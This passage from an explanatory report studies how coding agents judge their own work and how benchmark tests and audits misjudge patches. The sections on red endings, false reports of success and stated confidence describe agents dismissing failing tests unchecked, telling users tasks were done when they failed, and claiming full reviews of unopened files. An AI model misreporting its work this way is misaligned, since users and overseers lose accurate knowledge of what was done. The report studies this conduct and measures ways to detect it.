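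The agents differed in how often they ended green and in how much it meant.

| Agent | Stages that ended green | Passed, all stages | Passed after green | Passed after red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.3% | 68.4% | 68.6% | 68.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.0% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 46.4% |
| Hunyuan 4 Preview | 65.8% | 49.4% | 52.6% | 41.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 77.9% | 56.3% | 59.0% | 51.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 70.0% | 50.6% | 57.1% | 38.9% |
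| Qwen 3.8 | 77.6% | 49.0% | 51.0% | 42.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.3% | 49.4% | 49.6% | 20.0% |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 68.4% | 43.0% | 47.2% | 34.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 67.7% | 42.2% | 44.9% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.4% | 40.3% | 41.5% | 32.4% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the most successful agent, but its final test result barely predicted which stages had worked. Kimi K3 did slightly better after a red result than after a green one. Red results appear to be most meaningful for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, but each had fewer than 20 red stages. Gemini's 20.0% is consistent with one success in five, in which case one different outcome would have changed it by 20 points.

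### Tests that covered every requirement

In 68.4% of stages, the agent's checks covered every requirement in the specification. Of these stages, 54.9% passed the hidden tests for new behaviour, compared with 42.1% of stages where the checks covered only some requirements. Within the same stage, the difference was about 12 percentage points, more than twice the difference between green and red results. How much of the specification the checks covered was therefore better evidence about the agent's work than whether those checks passed, although part of the difference may exist because better agents test more thoroughly.

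Even so, 45% of the stages with full coverage failed. In most of these failures, the agent was building on an earlier mistake that it hadn't noticed. That explanation doesn't apply to 239 failed stages that were either the first or came right after a passed stage, and in which the agent tested every requirement and ended green. Of these failures, 54.4% are labeled as faulty logic or a misread specification, and 24.3% as a missed case or partial implementation. If a test exercises a requirement and passes on code that gets it wrong, the test must either expect the wrong result or leave out the input that would expose the error.

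Vague instructions were not the main cause. For each of 60 such stages, a researcher identified the first expectation in the hidden tests that the agent's code had failed to meet. The specifications stated it outright in 34 stages and implied it in 12. In the other 14, it followed from the project's existing code.

In 18% of failures on new behaviour, the hidden tests didn't compile, nearly always because of the agent's code. Often a function was missing or had the wrong type of argument, and 44% of the missing names appeared in the specification for that stage. An agent's own tests call a function by whatever name the agent gave it, so they can't expose this mistake.

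### Red endings

In 321 of the 367 stages that ended red (87.5%), the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated to its work or as having existed before. It had checked for an earlier failure by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage in only 23 of those 321 cases (7.2%).

Since 45.2% of the red stages passed the hidden tests for new behaviour, some of this mistrust may have been justified. But we can't tell from the pass rate how many of the dismissals were right. A stage can pass those tests even if the red result exposed damage to an older feature, and it can fail them because of a fault unrelated to the red result. The records show that agents rarely checked their explanations, but not that most of the explanations were false.

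The red results that end a stage are also an unusual sample, because when an agent takes a failure seriously and repairs the code, the stage ends green. The red results that remain are mostly those the agent had decided not to act on, so the 45.2% is weak evidence of how trustworthy red results are in general.

Rerunning the test on the starting code would usually take one command, but it would not always show whether the agent can ignore the failure. From the second stage on, the starting code includes the agent's own earlier work, so a test that already failed there may be failing because of a mistake the agent made in an earlier stage. In that case, the agent should still fix the mistake even though the failure is old.

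### False reports of success

Users seldom watch the tests run, so they learn the result from the agent's closing message. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 recorded runs of simulated customer service, in which a program checks whether the agent made the right changes to a database. In 36% of the 1,730 failed runs, or about 6% of all runs, the agent ended by claiming it had done what the customer wanted. Advani labeled the closing messages by key phrases, and a human reader agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200.

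Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that agents claim success less often when someone else can see the outcome, but Advani treats it as a hypothesis because telecom was the only such setting and differs from the others in many ways. In a second benchmark, coding agents recorded success in 75.8% of the failures Advani counted, which exclude runs with no recorded status. Those agents used older models such as GPT-4o.

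False reports are also common in real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from developers' sessions with the records of what the agents had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond it. In a separate set of 339 false or unsupported claims that agents had admitted after a user objected, 69% overstated what the work achieved.

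Many of these agents had a genuine green result. One passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to a different branch from the one the user was waiting for. Another ran a passing test of a plugin's start-up, using a stand-in for the real service, and assured the user that the program would no longer hang. The user tried it at once, and it hung. In both cases, the tests didn't cover what the agent then claimed.

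Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions from the same public collection, a much lower figure. The two results are compatible because Transluce counted a case as severe only if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences serious, such as an untested change going live, while Yang and colleagues counted any false or unsupported claim about the work. In Transluce's own sessions, the rate of severe overselling was 0.1%, so the rate can vary greatly between groups of users.

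Asking the agent to check again doesn't necessarily help. In a session from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked the agent to recheck a task item by item. The agent replied that all ten items were complete and the feature worked. In the next message, the developer reported that the feature crashed because a database column was missing.

Agents' admissions of failure appear to be more reliable than their claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with their records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which had claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a final file that differed from every version it had run, so any green result came from an earlier version and was no evidence that the last edit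 was sound.

Agents also misreport how thoroughly they looked. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files that fitted within each model's reading limit. The study counted a file as opened if the agent saw at least one line unique to it. Agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs. They claimed a full review in 53% of those incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in another 28%. Claude Opus 5 admitted the gap in 25 of 61 incomplete reviews, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 of 59. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted faults at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file.

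### Detecting false reports

A session record often contains enough evidence to expose a false report, but a model reading the record may still miss it. Advani asked five models whether the customer-service agents had completed their tasks. Given one false success and one real one, the best model rated the false one more suspicious only 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A simple detector based on word frequencies reached 83%. The models tended to treat confident closing language as a sign of completion.

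Advani also reports that, when each method could flag 10% of runs, the detector caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. This comparison exaggerates the difference. The precision figures imply that false successes made up about 45% of the judge's test cases but only 7% of the detector's, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its cases could have caught at most about 22% of the false successes.

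Checking each claim against the record works better. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the agents' reports and the records that preceded them. When they only asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them. When they had it compare each claim with the evidence, using their catalogue of error types, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. Part of the improvement over Advani's judges may come from using a newer model. This method can show that an agent never ran a test, but it can't reveal a fault that left no trace in the record.

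### Stated confidence

An agent that gave an honest probability of success would be more useful than one that only reported "done". In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult coding tasks. A second agent running the same model then estimated the chance that the patch was correct. It could read the code but not run it, so it had no test results to use. The last three columns show how often, in random pairs of one correct and one wrong patch, the correct patch received the higher estimate.

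| Model | Correct patches | Average estimate | Pairs ranked correctly before the work | After reading the patch | After searching it for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 62% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 53% | 51% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 64% | 55% | 64% |

All three models were far too confident, and their estimates barely separated good patches from bad ones. Estimates made before any code was written separated them slightly better, perhaps because a plausible patch distracts from how hard the task is. With only 100 tasks, those differences could be due to chance.

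Telling the second agent to look for bugs lowered its confidence. It also reduced the *expected calibration error*, the usual measure of calibration, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this measure groups predictions by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success rate. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the search for bugs lowered estimates for correct and wrong patches about equally, and applying a statistical correction to the original estimates instead reduced the error to 0.01.

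The corrected estimates would still hardly help to tell patches apart, so most of them must lie near 35%. With the review costs from the shop example, asking is best in that range, so the agent would ask about nearly every patch.

Confidence during the work was no better at predicting failure. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates of success partway through, confidence usually fell as the work went on, but about as much in runs that later succeeded as in runs that failed. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped to 17% three-quarters of the way through, below its true success rate of 27%, but was 61% for finished patches.

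In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents on long tasks stated their confidence with each action. Their confidence averaged 77% at the halfway point and 65% at the end, but only 31% of runs succeeded. The calibration errors, 0.46 and 0.34, equal the differences between average confidence and the success rate, which is possible only if agents were overconfident at every level of confidence, including when they expressed doubt.

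Favouritism towards their own work may contribute to agents' overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates were 23 points higher for its own patches than for those of another developer's model. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) also describes AI monitors that judge themselves leniently. But Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own and was still overconfident, so favouritism can't be the whole explanation.

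The problem extends beyond patches. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects, and grades them by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of six recent models met the group's standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. An agent with that preference may fail to recognise a better solution even when it can compare the two.

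### Sessions in which a verdict was not on offer

An agent that judges its own work poorly would do less harm if it knew when to ask somebody else. The agents in the FeatureArc records had no way to request a verdict, so the records can't show whether an agent that dismissed a red result would have asked about it or handed over the work anyway. ImpossibleBench suggests that the option to ask can matter a great deal, since GPT-5 passed far fewer of the impossible tasks once it could stop and call for a human.

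The Tencent researchers distinguish four levels of supervision, from a user who explains how to fix each failed stage to one who says nothing about earlier stages. They compared the ten agents only at the last level. At the third level, the user says whether each stage passed but not what went wrong. Running the same tasks at that level would show how often an agent rechecks a red result it had blamed on an old fault after the user says the stage failed.

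## Audits of the outside verdict itself

An agent that is told its work has failed still has to decide whether to believe the verdict. Some of the failures in BOBA-Bench, for example, may have been correct work that the hidden tests wrongly rejected. A verdict can also be wrong because the tests accept incorrect work. Auditors have to examine failed submissions to find tests that are too strict, and accepted submissions to find tests that are too lenient.

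### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI audited the 138 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required a particular implementation. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, which isn't in the task description. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test runs.

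In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, because they checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, the developers of SymPy fixed three faults in one function with a single pull request. The task based on it describes only one of the faults, but the tests check all three. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

If the 362 tasks outside the audit were all sound, 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *SWE-bench Verified*, gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The label is part of a programme of benchmark reviews that Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Three developers had checked every task for such faults before the benchmark came out, so the faults are evidently easy to miss.

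A correct patch can still pass a faulty task if the agent happens to choose the name that the tests expect. Claude Opus 5 stood at 97% on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard in September 2026. With only 15 failures in 500 tasks, the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have inferred the missing requirements from the code, or the engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly.

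The agent may also have seen the answers in training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all of them reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled which version of Django had introduced it. On a task like this, a pass may depend more on memory than on the quality of the patch.

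OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final judgement. Five engineers also reviewed each one separately. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. The engineers' labels for the type of fault matched the agents' in 74% of cases. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so both counts could be too low.

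This audit also covered tests that were too lenient. The engineers named leniency as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the figure was 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The earlier audit was unlikely to find such tests because it was limited to tasks that a model often failed.

### Tests that accept wrong work

In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined programs accepted by AtCoder, a programming contest site whose hidden tests decide whether a submission counts as correct. They took up to 200 accepted programs for each of 106 problems, 20,375 in total. Coding agents then wrote up to 50 new test inputs per problem. The agents saw the problem statement and one correct human solution, but not the official tests or the programs under audit.

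To guard against mistakes in the agents' tests, Xie and colleagues took the expected output from eight accepted human solutions instead of from the agent. They also had a language model write a program for each problem that checks whether an input obeys the rules in the problem statement. If a problem promises a graph without cycles, for example, a solution that fails on a graph with a cycle may still be correct. The table shows the failures found by Codex (running GPT-5.4) that remained after both checks.

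| Step | Programs |
|---|---|
| Failed Codex's tests but showed no wrong answer or crash on the official ones | 746 |
| The official tests rejected the program as too slow when rerun | −10 |
| The failure did not recur | −7 |
| A larger vote among accepted programs favoured the suspect's answer | −125 |
| The difference was only rounding | −15 |
| Verified as wrong | 589 |

The 589 programs are 2.9% of the sample. Of the 125 that the larger vote cleared, 123 came from one problem, where the eight reference solutions were in the minority. As a further check, a model wrote new solutions to the problems without seeing the earlier results, and these solutions matched the expected output in all 589 cases.

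With all five agents that Xie and colleagues tried, the total rose to 906, or 4.4%. The input check excluded 1,094 programs that had failed only on inputs the rules forbid. People reviewed a sample of 203 findings and overturned none. The 906 are a minimum because other tests might expose more faults. Xie and colleagues don't extend the rate to the site as a whole.

The official tests were still slightly better overall. When rerun on 26,682 programs that AtCoder had rejected, the official tests caught 93.6% of the logic errors, while the agents' tests caught 91.9% to 93.2%. The agents' tests did much better here than the self-written tests in earlier experiments. One likely reason is that the expected outputs, which models often get wrong, came from accepted solutions that an agent working on a new feature wouldn't have.

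Lenient tests are probably more common in benchmarks built from ordinary projects than in those built from programming contests. Contest organisers write tests specifically to catch wrong programs, while a typical SWE-bench task has a single test for the reported problem.

### Patches that maintainers would merge

Hidden tests stand in for the judgement of a project's maintainers. METR (2026) compared the two by having four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They could not run the project's automated checks, but they knew that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR asked them not to penalise an agent for not writing tests.

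The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. With so few patches, the true rate could be anywhere from 54% to 80%. This is the study's closest measure of agreement between human reviewers, because no two maintainers reviewed the same patch. METR divided one project's patches between two maintainers and assigned one maintainer to each of the other projects.

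METR treats 68%, the merge rate for human patches, as a perfect score and divides each model's merge rate by it, so a model with 34% of its patches merged would score 50%. On this scale, merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below test scores, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points. The adjustment assumes that maintainers would turn down good agent patches as often as good human ones. If maintainers accepted some human patches more readily because they recognised them from the projects' code, 68% is too high a baseline and the agents' adjusted scores are too low.

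Many of these rejections don't mean that the tests passed broken code. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, and others because they left the issue unsolved or damaged another part of the project. The strictness of individual reviewers may also have affected the results. The adjusted difference was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, and Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents could not respond to a review as a human contributor would.

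METR also checked whether the tests had rejected good patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid work for only one issue. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, because METR's sample was small and not random, and it judged particular failed patches, whereas OpenAI examined whether the tests could reject a good one.

### How FrontierCode grades a patch

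Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a benchmark meant to judge patches by whether maintainers would merge them. The coding company Cognition recruited more than 20 open-source maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers wrote down what they would require before merging a patch, and the benchmark checks those requirements in several ways.

| Question | Check |
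|---|---|
| Does the patch solve the problem? | Hidden tests, which a language model can adapt to the names in the patch |
| Does it build without breaking anything? | The project's own commands have to finish without an error |
| Do the agent's tests detect the problem? | They have to fail on the old code |
| Does it change only what it needs to? | Limits on the files and the number of lines changed |
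| Does it suit the project? | A language model compares it with the maintainer's written criteria |

Some requirements are *blockers*, meaning a maintainer would not merge a patch that failed to meet them. A patch that misses even one blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted total of the requirements it meets. Each task's author looks for weak criteria by trying to get a deliberately wrong solution to pass and a valid solution with a different design to fail.

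Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) keeps this method, with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that an agent could infer from the prompt and the code. If the prompt reports a bug in one function and a related function has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at release, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%.

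OpenAI counted tests for unstated behaviour as faults, while FrontierCode includes them on purpose. The two positions are compatible if an agent could reasonably infer the behaviour, but people can disagree about whether it could. In the shop example, the bug report mentions only "some products". A maintainer could fairly expect the agent to consider products without ratings, but an auditor could call a hidden test for them too broad.

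The merge standard can also reject code that works. One task required the agent to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout the project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the other lines directly. The output was the same, but the code failed a merge requirement because a later change to the function could send the two parts of the warning to different places. This rejection is a false red only if the goal is working code rather than code that is easy to maintain.

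A merged patch isn't necessarily correct, either. While preparing version 2.0, Cognition often found cases that the developers had overlooked in their own solutions, including a security flaw that it reported to the project. Its reference solution differs from the merged code in 80% of tasks, though some of those differences may not be corrections.

FrontierCode's accuracy is harder to establish. Its first announcement gives an error rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, but applies this figure to false positives in one place and to all grading errors in another. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* carries the label "Not enough info". Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this also makes the tasks hard for outsiders to audit. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should have an audit trail that includes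 audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

### How far one rejection should move an agent

None of these audits gives both error rates for one verdict, so this example assumes a verdict that fails 10% of correct work and passes 5% of faulty work. The 5% rate is plausible for contest tests. If 4.4% of the programs AtCoder accepted were wrong, and it had correctly rejected an equal number of programs, it would have accepted about 4% of all wrong programs.

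An agent is 95% confident in a patch, and the verdict is a fail. Out of 1,000 such patches, 950 are correct and 95 of those fail. The other 50 are wrong and 47.5 of those fail. The probability that a failed patch is correct is therefore

95 ÷ (95 + 47.5) = 67%

SSV's rule for accepting or asking treats the strong verdict as correct, which would make this probability zero. The next table shows how the probability changes with the agent's initial confidence and with the share of correct work that the verdict wrongly fails. The last row sets that share at 32%, the proportion of merged human patches that METR's maintainers turned down, and assumes that all the merged patches deserved to be merged.

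| Correct work that fails | Confidence after a fail, starting at 95% | Starting at 80% | Starting at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 4% | 2% |
| 10% | 67% | 30% | 14% |
| 32% | 86% | 57% | 34% |

At the 10% rate, a rejected patch is still more likely right than wrong only if the agent could justify more than about 90% confidence in it beforehand. Few agents can, given how far models overestimated their own patches when Kaddour and colleagues asked them. An agent that is right only 60% of the time when it claims 95% confidence should start from 60%, and one rejection should lower that to 14%.

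The reason for a failure can matter more than the average error rate. Cuadron and Gupta's false alarms affected correct submissions at random, but a faulty test rejects the same kinds of correct patch every time. If the agent learns that a test failed because it imports a function not named in the request, the failure is hardly evidence against the patch. If the patch returned a wrong value for an input that the request covers, the agent should lower its confidence in the patch much further than the average rate suggests.

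Running the same tests again adds no information, because a faulty test will fail the patch again. A second failing verdict, from a reviewer with the same error rates but independent mistakes, would lower the agent's confidence in the patch from 67% to 17%. With the review costs used earlier, an agent at 67% does best to ask for that second verdict, while an agent whose confidence has dropped to 14% should treat the patch as wrong and start looking for the fault.
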